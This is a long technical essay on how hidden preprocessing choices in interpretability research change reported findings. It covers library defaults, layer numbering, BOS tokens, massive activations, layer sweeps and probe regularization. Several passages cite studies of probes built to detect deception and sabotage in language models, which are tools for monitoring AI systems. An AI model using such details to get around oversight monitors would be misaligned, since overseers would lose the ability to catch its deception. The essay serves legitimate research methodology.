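# How unreported preprocessing choices change interpretability findings, and what researchers should report

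## How an interpretability finding is made

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a neural network produces its outputs. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability study the numbers the network computes between input and output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers either take a network apart and work out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. In either case, a finding is a statement about the inside of a model, such as that a certain layer encodes whether a claim is true, or that a few components carry out a grammatical task.

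Before making such a statement, a researcher has to decide which of the network's internal values to collect, how to transform them and what to compare them with. Papers often leave out some of these preprocessing choices, and a different but equally defensible choice can change the result.

### One sentence through a transformer

Much of the work on the internals of transformer language models has used the test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right continuation is "Mary", and researchers call the task indirect object identification. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured how often several models complete such sentences correctly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, did so 92% of the time.

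The model's software first splits the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Here there are fourteen tokens, one for each of the thirteen words and one for the comma. Some software also adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front. The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds another that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes each token as now having its own residual stream, a running vector that all later parts of the model read from and add to.

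Twelve layers follow, each with two modules. The attention module consists of twelve heads that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector for the last word, "to", can come to carry information about who was in the store. The second module, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

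h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream and h′ its state between the two modules. Because each module only adds, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the modules have written so far. That is why researchers can speak of the contribution of a single attention head. The equations leave out layer normalization, an operation that in GPT-2 centers and rescales the vector each module reads.

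After the last layer, the model converts the vector for "to" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities for the next token. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is a common measure of how well the model does the task.

An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. For a 14-token sentence, reading the residual stream at the start and after each of twelve layers gives 13 vectors per token, or 182 in all. *Locate, Steer, and Improve (2026)*, another survey, also marks the state midway through each layer, which brings the total to 350. The phrase "layer 6 activations" could therefore refer to several different vectors, and a finding may be based on any of them.

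### The main methods and the claims they support

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at the word "to" from thousands of Mary-and-John sentences and train a probe to predict whether the correct name came first or second. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new sentences supports the claim that the information is present in a form the probe can decode. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses the information. The information may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may rely on something correlated with the property. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe can be too simple to decode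 it. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

An attribution score estimates how much each input or component contributed to an output. The simplest scores use gradients: how much would the logit for "Mary" change if the vector for a given word changed slightly? Other methods bring in a baseline, a reference input or activation with which to compare the real one. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores the connections between components by

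score ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupt)

Here M is a measure such as the logit difference, h_clean is the signal along a connection on the original sentence, and h_corrupt is the signal on an altered one. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give scores for every connection at once. The scores are linear approximations, so they can miss effects that depend on several components together. Such scores indicate what probably mattered, relative to the baseline. Scores for input words do not show how the model processed those words.

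Ablation replaces the estimate with an experiment. The researcher runs the model again with one component's activation replaced, and computes

effect = M(original run) − M(run with the component replaced)

The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the component takes on another input, such as the same sentence with Mary as the giver. Using a value from another input is usually called activation patching. If the model then loses most of its preference for "Mary", the component was necessary for the behavior on those inputs, with that replacement. If the preference doesn't change, the component may still have contributed, because other parts of the network can make up for its loss. Researchers also test circuits this way. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behavior. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers replace everything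 outside it and check whether the behavior remains. Few circuits pass this test fully, and Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioral variance that a circuit explains at 60–80%.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to activations to change what the model does. A popular recipe takes the mean activation on examples of a behavior and subtracts the mean on examples without it. For refusals, the examples would be requests the model declines and matched requests it answers. During generation the researcher computes

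h̃ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. If refusals become more frequent as α grows, the direction has a causal influence on refusing. Whether the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it is a separate matter, since an added vector can affect several processes at once and produce the behavior by an unusual route.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and its decoder uses them to build a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimizes

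‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than the activation has dimensions. Researchers call each direction a feature, look at the passages where it is most active, and give it a label such as "names of recipients". These passages support a claim about when the feature is active. To claim that the model uses the feature, researchers have to ablate it or steer with it and watch the output.

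### Centering, scaling and whitening

Most of these methods can run on raw activations, but researchers often transform the activations first. A collection of activations x has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Four transformations are common.

| Transformation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | x − μ | The collection has mean zero |
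| Unit-norm scaling | x / ‖x‖ | Every vector has length 1 |
| Standardization | (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ for each dimension j | Every dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Whitening | W(x − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ | All directions have variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated |

Subtracting the mean activation can make two concepts that looked nearly identical look exactly opposite. Suppose a model's activations for the two concepts are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Researchers often compare such vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The dot product is 99 and each vector has squared length 101, so the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The mean of the two vectors is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

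The similarity also depends on which text the researcher uses to estimate the mean. If other text had given a mean of (9, 0), the centered vectors would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a similarity of 0. All three numbers are correct. The value 0.98 is the similarity between the vectors as the model computes them, while the other two are similarities after subtracting a mean. A reader who learns only that the concepts "have similar representations" cannot tell which of these the researcher measured. Real models can also have large shared coordinates, because a few dimensions can carry extremely large values, known as massive activations.

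Unit-norm scaling would not change the cosine similarity of 0.98, because cosine similarity already ignores length. Standardization would fail on this pair because the first coordinate does not vary, so its standard deviation is zero. The term "standardization" is also used more loosely than the table suggests. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) defines it as division by the standard deviation alone and treats centering as a frequent but optional addition.

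The term "whitening" is even less specific. Kessy and colleagues show that infinitely many matrices W satisfy the condition in the table, each a rotation of the others. For example, PCA whitening aligns the new dimensions with the directions of greatest variance, while ZCA whitening keeps the result as close as possible to the original data. All of these matrices give the same cosine similarities, because the dot product of two whitened vectors depends on W only through WᵀW, which is fixed. Individual coordinates do change, so any analysis that ranks or interprets single dimensions depends on which matrix the researcher picked.

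Whitening divides by the square root of the variance in each direction, which is unstable where the variance is tiny and impossible where it is zero, as happens whenever there are fewer activations than dimensions. Software therefore usually adds a small constant ε to the variances. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) writes out this step for images. The size of ε is another setting that affects the result. A direction with variance 0.0001 grows by a factor of 100 under exact whitening, but only by about 10 when ε is 0.01.

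### Why the choices stay hidden

Some of these choices are software defaults. TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and editing activations. By default, its older loader folds layer normalization into neighboring weights and centers the weights that write to the residual stream, which, according to TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* documentation, means subtracting their mean. In a model like GPT-2, centering doesn't change the predictions, because layer normalization would remove that mean anyway, but it does change the residual-stream activations that a researcher collects. The loader recommended since version 3.0 keeps the original weights, so two papers can both report using TransformerLens but rely on different activations. The library also puts a BOS token in front of the text by default, even for models trained without one, according to the notes in TransformerLens'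 *HookedTransformer.py*.

Other choices, such as dropping padding, skipping special tokens or subtracting a mean, seem routine. Each may take one line near the top of a script, and few people think of it as part of the argument. Noël (2026) acknowledges in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that an earlier draft omitted such a convention because "it did not look like a choice".

An SAE feature is active on many tokens, so a researcher who measures its effect by ablation has to pick one or a few of them. Researchers usually pick the token where the feature is most active. Because the SAE computes that activity, the choice of token depends on the tool being tested. A researcher who swaps in a second SAE for comparison will often measure at a different token without having decided to, and any difference in the results will then combine the effects of changing the SAE and changing the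 token.

Five small choices with three reasonable options each allow 243 different analyses of the same data. A specification is one complete set of such choices, including the layer, tokens, baseline, and metric. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined 15,840 specifications for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task alone. A typical paper reports results from one or a few specifications and describes them only partly.

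### Reproduction, replication and robustness

Researchers can check a finding in several ways, and they have used the terms for these loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates three. Reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. Replication tests the same question on independent data. Robustness is whether the answer holds when the data stay the same and the analysis changes in justifiable ways. In interpretability, it makes sense to count tests with a new implementation or a new model as replication too. AI researchers sometimes use different categories. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "results reproducibility" for getting similar values from a reimplementation, and "inferential reproducibility" for reaching similar conclusions from a different experimental setup.

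Hidden preprocessing affects reproduction, replication and robustness checks differently. Suppose a team reports that a probe on layer 6 can tell which name is the recipient, but doesn't mention that its library centered the activations by default. Anyone who reruns the team's code will get the same accuracy, because the same default applies, so the reproduction won't reveal any dependence on centering. Someone who replicates the work from the paper's text, using a library that does not center, may get a lower accuracy and be unable to tell whether the original claim was wrong or the description incomplete. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of a large study of published research, similarly notes that a reproduction can fail because the authors described their data preparation ambiguously, and that such a failure does not prove the finding incorrect. A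 robustness check would compare the probe's accuracy with and without centering, but someone must first notice that centering was a choice.

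## Choosing which layer and tokens to read

The software that loads a model may change its weights before a researcher collects any activations. The researcher then chooses tokens and layers from whatever activations that software produces.

### What a library changes when it loads a model

The company Hugging Face hosts most openly available language models and maintains the transformers library for running them. TransformerLens' older loader rebuilds each model in its own code and processes the weights by default. The current loader wraps the Hugging Face version instead. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, researchers can restore the old processing by calling enable_compatibility_mode. By default, that call makes the same four changes as the old loader.

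| Processing step | What it does | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding layer normalization | Moves the normalization's learned scale and shift into the next weight matrix | The normalized vector that each module reads | The residual stream and the predictions |
| Centering the writing weights | Removes the average of a vector's own coordinates before it enters the residual stream | The residual stream | The predictions, in models with LayerNorm |
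| Centering the unembedding | Subtracts the average logit from every logit | Individual logits | Differences between logits, and probabilities |
| Folding value biases | Moves the constant part of each attention head's output into a bias for the whole layer | Each head's output | The layer's total output |

Folding does not change the model's predictions. As TransformerLens' documentation defines it, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their root mean square, multiplies by a learned scale w and adds a learned shift b. A linear map with weights W and bias B follows. Adding bW to B, then multiplying each row of W by the matching entry of w, gives the same result without separate scale and shift steps.

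Centering here means subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so (10, 12, 14) becomes (−2, 0, 2). It differs from subtracting the mean activation of a collection. Centering doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, but it lowers the cosine similarity of (10, 12, 14) and (14, 12, 10) from 0.96 to −1.

Many recent models, including Meta's Llama family, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Removing the average of the coordinates would therefore change these models' predictions. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should disable bias folding and weight centering when they fold RMSNorm. The TransformerLens source code shows that the old loader also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLPs. The same line of code can therefore give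 processed weights for one model and partly processed weights for another.

Folding value biases changes what zeroing an attention head removes. In GPT-2, part of each head's output is the same for every text. Setting a head's output to zero in the original model removes this constant part too, but after folding, it remains in the layer's bias. Two teams that both report "zeroing head 5 in layer 6" may therefore have run different experiments if only one folded the biases.

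Libraries that use the Hugging Face code directly avoid this processing but depend on details of that code. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes a change in version 4.54 of transformers that caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Llama and Qwen layers had returned a tuple, a list-like container, containing the activations, but now returned the activations alone. A script that takes item 0 of the old output gets the activations for every text in the batch. On the new output, the same script gets only those for the first text, and it can do so without crashing. The nnterp library checks array shapes whenever it loads a model, and it caught the change on the first day. It also tests that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions affect the output.

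Numerical precision is another loading option. TransformerLens uses 32-bit numbers by default, but researchers often run larger models in 16-bit formats to save memory. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ran Google's Gemma models in bfloat16 and other models in float16, then trained SAEs in 32 bits and computed covariances in 64. The rounding is small for most coordinates. But between 1,024 and 2,048, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 3 to a coordinate of 1,504 leaves it at 1,504. Activations do reach that size, as the section on massive activations below explains. The old TransformerLens loader logs a warning against processing weights at reduced precision, presumably because the processed weights have to be rounded again.

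### What "layer 6" refers to

Delisle and Tan number layers from 0 and read each one after its attention and MLP modules, before the next normalization, so their layer 6 in GPT-2 is the output of the seventh layer. In TransformerLens, blocks.6.hook_in is the vector that enters the seventh layer, which is the output of the sixth. Setting stop_at_layer=6 returns the same vector, because it runs only the embedding and layers 0 to 5. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) count attention and MLP modules separately, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B become 64 blocks, and block 4 is the MLP in the second layer.

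Being off by one layer can matter a lot near the start and end of a model. Delisle and Tan studied Pythia-160M, a small open model, and measured how much of the activation variance lies along the leading direction, the one in which activations vary most.

| Where they read Pythia-160M | Share of variance along the leading direction |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
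| Layer 3 | 93% |
| Layer 6 | 92% |
| Layer 9 | 78% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11, the last | 64% |
| Layer 11 after the final normalization | 6% |

The share of variance in one direction barely changes from one layer to the next in the middle of the model, but it almost triples between layers 1 and 2. For "final-layer activations", the share could be 64% or 6%, depending on whether the researcher read them before or after normalization. In untrained copies of the same model, the share stayed at about 5% or less everywhere, so the pattern comes from training.

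### Padding, BOS and chat templates

To process several texts at once, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all are the same length. TransformerLens pads on the right by default. Suppose a batch contains the 14-token sentence about Mary and John and another text of 20 tokens. A script that reads the last position will get the final token of the longer text, but for the sentence about Mary and John it will get padding, six places after "to". Padding on the left puts every text's final token in the last position, but then position 0 holds padding in the shorter texts.

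TransformerLens adds a BOS token when the input is a string, but not when the researcher passes token IDs. Some models also have their own defaults. The older loader, for example, omits the token for Bloom models.

Chat templates add further special tokens, including markers around each message that show who is speaking. If the template includes a BOS token and the library also adds one by default, the prompt will have two. The template also usually puts markers after the user's message to end that turn and open the model's, so the "last token of the prompt" is a marker or a line break rather than the user's last word. Reading there can make sense because the model starts its answer from that position, but a reader of the paper needs to know which token the researcher meant.

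### Massive activations and attention sinks

The first position deserves special care because of massive activations and attention sinks, which often occur together. Massive activations are extreme values in a few dimensions of a vector, often thousands of times the usual size. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens, regardless of the token's meaning. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations in the first position, but they rarely did so elsewhere.

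This happens because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text. In the trained models, this map turns the token's vector toward a direction that an early MLP amplifies, roughly in proportion to the square of the alignment. Because modules only add to the residual stream, the resulting extreme values stay there until a late module adds nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62, so researchers who read only the first or last layers may miss them.

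Periods and line breaks can develop massive activations too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that combine standard attention with a variant that needs less compute. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the massive activations appeared at "Summer" and at the first period. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single input channel of the MLP that produces them. The massive activation appears once the value in that channel passes a threshold.

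Massive activations help create attention sinks. Before each attention module, normalization shrinks an affected token's vector to an ordinary length. Because a few huge coordinates dominate the vector, the result is nearly the same for every affected token. Many heads learn to attend to this nearly constant vector, which lets them add little to the residual stream when other tokens don't matter.

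Very large activations and attention sinks can occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding an extra normalization after each module cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but barely changed the measured rate of attention sinks, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. Whether researchers need to worry about the first token therefore depends on the model's architecture.

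### How one position can dominate a statistic

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, worked out what one very long vector does to a collection. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Write c for M/R, and α for how closely the other vectors align with the first one, from 0 to 1. Then the share of the total squared length that lies along a single direction is at least

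(c + α) / (c + 1)

If a text has 128 tokens, and the first vector has length 100 while the others have length 1, then M is 10,000, R is 127 and c is about 79. Even if the other vectors are orthogonal to the first (α = 0), one direction accounts for almost 99% of the total squared length. In the models Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured, the length of the BOS vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers.

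To test the cause, they removed only what the first MLP adds to the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The BOS vector then stayed no more than twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, and the attention sinks disappeared.

Including the first position can make a good SAE look useless. Noël evaluated an SAE from Gemma Scope, a set that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. Its explained variance was 0.863 without position 0 and −3.5 with it. Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance, so −3.5 means the error was 4.5 times the variance. The cosine similarity between the original activation and its reconstruction was 0.44 at position 0 and about 0.93 elsewhere. According to Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope excludes start, end and padding tokens, so the −3.5 comes partly from testing the SAE on activations outside its intended range.

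Dropping the first position does not always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan removed different sets of tokens and, each time, recomputed the share of variance along the leading direction in the middle layer of several models.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
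| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Leaving out one position may work for one model and tokenizer setting but do almost nothing for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% afterward, so massive activations must also occur at other positions. The Llama result also depends on the BOS token. Without one, the share was still 91% after the filter, perhaps because delimiters or other tokens then develop the large values.

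Gemma-2-2B required removing all special tokens. When Delisle and Tan allowed texts of up to 512 tokens, dropping position 0 didn't change Gemma's share. Left padding would explain this, because position 0 would then hold padding in almost every text and the BOS token would come later. Whatever the cause, naming the types of token to exclude is safer than naming an array position.

Text length also changes the leading direction's share, since a single position carries more weight among 128 than among 2,049. For Pythia-160M without an added BOS token, Delisle and Tan found that the share was 88% with 128-token texts, 67% with 512-token texts, and 33% with 2,049-token stretches of joined documents.

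One reason to keep the first position is that the model uses it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along the leading direction with its overall average, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for the same position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. Llama's predictions therefore depend on the large value at the start of the text, but that value carries almost no information about what the text says. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the average for each position still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, which fits the finding that its large values also occur at positions other than the first. Researchers studying attention sinks should keep these tokens, but those studying how a model represents sentiment can usually drop them from the analysis, as long as the model still runs with them. Massive activations also make SAE features less stable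 across training runs, and some developers filter out activations with very large norms before training.

### The last token or an average

A probe needs one vector per text, or a rule for combining scores from several tokens. The last token is a natural choice because only its activation can draw on the whole text. Averaging over tokens makes the result depend less on how a text ends. But if the average includes a massive activation, it may reflect the text's length. Suppose the first token's vector has a norm of 1,000 and is the same in every text. It contributes a vector of norm 20 to an average over 50 tokens, but only norm 10 to an average over 100. If the deceptive answers in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a probe could separate them by this contribution alone.

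Published comparisons disagree on how much the choice of tokens matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probing the last token with probing an average over tokens, using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For sentiment, averaging raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Scoring every token and keeping the maximum was worse in every case. The probe's direction came from last tokens and may not suit other tokens, so this result is weak evidence against taking the maximum in general.

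Delisle and Tan found much larger differences when they trained probes on 20 SAE features instead of full activations. Across four text classification tasks and eight models, averaging over up to 64 tokens gave accuracies 8 to 18 points higher than using only the last token. In GPT-2, accuracy was 75% with averaging and 63% with the last token. This is probably because an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens. Many of the 20 selected features may be zero at the last token, while an average includes any that were active earlier in the text.

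Other researchers learn from data how much each token should count. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read only the tokens inside a chosen mask. One version learns a weight for each of these tokens, and the weights sum to 1. The paper also plots token-by-token scores for two examples that differ only in whether the system prompt sets up a deceptive or an honest persona. Unlike a single score per response, such plots can show whether a high score comes from the whole response or from a few tokens. Researchers who use learned weights still have to choose and report the mask.

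### Fixing, validating or searching for a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer in one of three ways. They can fix it before seeing any results, choose it on validation data and report the score on separate test data, or test every layer and report the best score.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, uses six layers at fixed fractions of the model's depth, from 0.3 to 0.9. In a 32-layer model these are layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29. The rule works for models of different sizes and prevents researchers from choosing a layer because it happened to give good results. However, it could miss a layer where the information is easier to decode, so a poor result would be weaker evidence about the model as a whole.

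Reporting the best layer of a sweep makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a model has 32 layers and none of them contains any information about a yes-or-no property. With 100 test items, a probe's accuracy at any one layer will be around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers' results are independent, the best of the 32 will on average be about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

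50% + 2.07 × 5 ≈ 60%

A layer chosen in advance would score 60% or higher by luck only 3% of the time, so that score would look statistically significant. But in a sweep of 32 independent layers, the chance that at least one would score that high by luck is about 60%.

Real layers are not independent. Each one adds to the same residual stream, so neighboring probes tend to get the same items right. If the chance errors at every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected best score becomes

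50% + 2.07 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

If the correlation between layers is 0.5, the expected best score is about 57%, and if it is 0.9, about 53%. Using more test items also lowers the expected best score, to 53% with 1,000 independent items per layer, even when the layers are unrelated. The formula gives only a rough idea because neighboring layers are more correlated than distant ones. A researcher can measure the real effect by repeatedly shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole sweep and recording the best score.

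Also searching over other settings raises the expected best score further. With three ways of combining tokens and three types of probe, 32 layers give 288 combinations. If their scores were independent and every probe were only guessing, the best would be expected to score about 64%. Choosing the combination on validation data removes this bias from the reported score, provided the test items played no part in the choice.

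*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose its probe type, layer and token rule in two steps. With the probe type and token averaging fixed, it first kept the five layers with the highest average AUROC across domains. It then compared all combinations of probe type and token rule at those layers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the search selected logistic regression on averaged tokens at layer 33. For several other models, the paper reports results at the best-performing layer. This kind of search can inflate scores. However, in every model family, the same layer was best for the base model and the chat model trained from it. This suggests that the search picked up more than noise, although the two models share most of their structure and may share some errors.

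The choice of layer sometimes matters much less than the choice of data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports results for 2,000 deception probes that differed in their training prompts, dataset, layer and token selection. The choice of which pair of system prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while layer explained 2.7% and token selection 0.6%. One of the token rules used only the chat template's tokens, so using only those tokens can't have made much difference on average. But the probes covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including the first few layers might well have shown a larger effect.

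An intervention can have a large effect at one layer and almost none at another. Delisle and Tan removed the component along the leading direction from the output of one MLP at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 10.91 at layer 1 but left it at 2.60 at layer 10. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11 at layer 3 but only to 2.70 at layer 4, so an intervention's effect at one layer may not predict its effect at the next. The edit targeted massive activations rather than a concept such as honesty, so these numbers don't predict how much a steering vector's effect would vary across layers.

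The best layer also depends on the purpose of the work. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that tasks which use a text's activations as a summary of its content work best in the middle layers, while generating text benefits from the model's full depth. A researcher can therefore start a steering experiment at the layer that worked best for a probe, but should test that layer again for steering.

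### How the errors show up

Few of these errors produce an error message. They usually show up as odd values or results that change when they shouldn't, and each is fairly easy to check for.

| Error | Typical symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The library centered the weights unnoticed | The coordinates of every residual vector add up to almost exactly zero | Add up the coordinates of a few vectors |
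| Wrong layer number or read point | The result looks plausible but doesn't match the paper's | Write the saved vector back at the stated point; the model's output should not change |
| A software update changed the output format | The array has lost its batch dimension, or results change with the same script | Test the array's shape and record software versions |
| Rounding at low precision | A small difference between conditions disappears in 32-bit numbers | Rerun a sample in 32 bits |
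| The script reads padding as text | Results depend on which texts share a batch | Process the same texts one at a time |
| BOS is missing or doubled | The first word has an extremely long vector, or the text starts with two BOS tokens | Print the tokens the model actually received |
| Massive activations remain in the data | Explained variance is close to 1 or below 0, and averaged vectors all point almost the same way | Print the length of the vector at each position |
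| The test data chose the layer | One layer stands out while its neighbors are near chance, and its score falls on new items | Repeat the sweep with shuffled labels |

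## Centering and scaling activations for a probe

Researchers often subtract a mean from the activations or rescale them before training a probe. Whether this affects the probe's predictions depends on the type of probe and how they train it.

### Logistic regression and its penalty

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out a common training objective:

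−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The probe computes its probabilities from the score w·h + b. The first term of the loss penalizes wrong or low-confidence predictions on the N training examples. The second term is an L2 penalty that keeps the weights small, and α sets its strength. The penalty excludes the intercept b.

That is why centering makes no difference here. After subtracting a mean μ, the score is

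w·(h − μ) + b = w·h + (b − w·μ)

Subtracting the mean activation μ doesn't change the best weights w or the predictions of a linear probe with an unpenalized intercept b, because training can raise b by w·μ to compensate. A probe without an intercept can't make this correction. Suppose that in one dimension honest texts have the value 10 and deceptive texts 12. The scores 10w and 12w always have the same sign, so the probe puts every text in one class. Subtracting 11 gives −1 and 1, which the probe can separate perfectly. Centering can also matter when software penalizes the intercept, as the liblinear option in the Python library scikit-learn does.

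Scaling interacts with the penalty. Suppose a researcher divides every activation by s and trains weights w′ on the result. The score w′·(h/s) + b is the same as w·h + b with w = w′/s. The penalty in terms of w is then

α‖w′‖² = αs²‖w‖²

Dividing the activations by s without changing α therefore has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by s². If activations have a typical length of 100 and the researcher divides them all by 100, the penalty becomes 10,000 times as strong.

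A penalty setting therefore means little unless the paper also gives the scale of the activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that its probes use standardized activations and C = 0.5, where C is scikit-learn's inverse penalty. The number of examples also matters, because scikit-learn sums the loss instead of averaging it. In the objective above, α equals 1/(2CN), so the same C gives a tenth of the penalty when there are ten times as many examples.

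Standardization turns the penalty into α Σ σⱼ²wⱼ², where σⱼ is the standard deviation of dimension j. Without standardization, high-variance dimensions largely escape the penalty, because a small weight on such a dimension is enough to move the score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives a less accurate reason for standardizing, that these dimensions would otherwise dominate the penalty. Standardizing helps when the concept lies in low-variance dimensions, but it can hurt when those dimensions are mostly noise.

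Without a penalty on the weights, scaling the activations shouldn't matter if training reaches the optimum, but training may stop earlier. Scale then matters because smaller activations need larger weights, which take longer to reach. The probes in *Telling FIBS* have no L2 term, and the settings search also ruled out weight decay, a similar way of shrinking weights. For the linear probes, validation loss was 0.620 at the lowest learning rate searched and 0.339 at the highest, so a still higher rate would probably have done better.

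### Dividing each vector by its own length

Unit-norm scaling divides each vector by its own norm, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce or undo it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) makes this point about layer normalization in structural probes, which estimate the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree from the difference between their activations. Such a probe can account for the normalization's centering, learned scale and learned shift, but not the division by each token's standard deviation. In GPT-2, the results were almost the same with and without normalization.

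Other comparisons also found small effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit norm, and on the activations' lengths alone. Scaling to unit norm barely reduced accuracy, while probes trained only on the lengths stayed near chance. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) detects harmful requests by projecting activations at each layer onto a direction and passing the results to a small classifier. Scaling both activations and directions to unit length raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 1.8 to 2.3 points according to the paper's table, or 1.3 to 1.8 according to its text.

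### Difference of means and covariance

One common probe uses the difference between the mean activations of the two classes as its direction w, so it has no weights to train. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detection, includes one. The probe classifies a text by comparing w·h with a threshold, where h is the text's activation. Centering subtracts the mean activation μ from every h. This doesn't change w, because both class means move by the same amount, but it lowers every score by w·μ, so a threshold chosen on raw activations is wrong for centered ones.

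This direction doesn't account for how much activations vary within each class. The covariance-corrected version, known as linear discriminant analysis, uses Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose Σ is diag(100, 1) and the class means differ by (2, 1). The difference-of-means direction is (2, 1), which relies mostly on the first dimension, where the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 10. The corrected direction is (2/100, 1/1) = (0.02, 1), which relies almost entirely on the second dimension, where the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1. If both classes are normally distributed, the difference-of-means direction gives an AUROC of 0.57 and the corrected direction gives 0.76.

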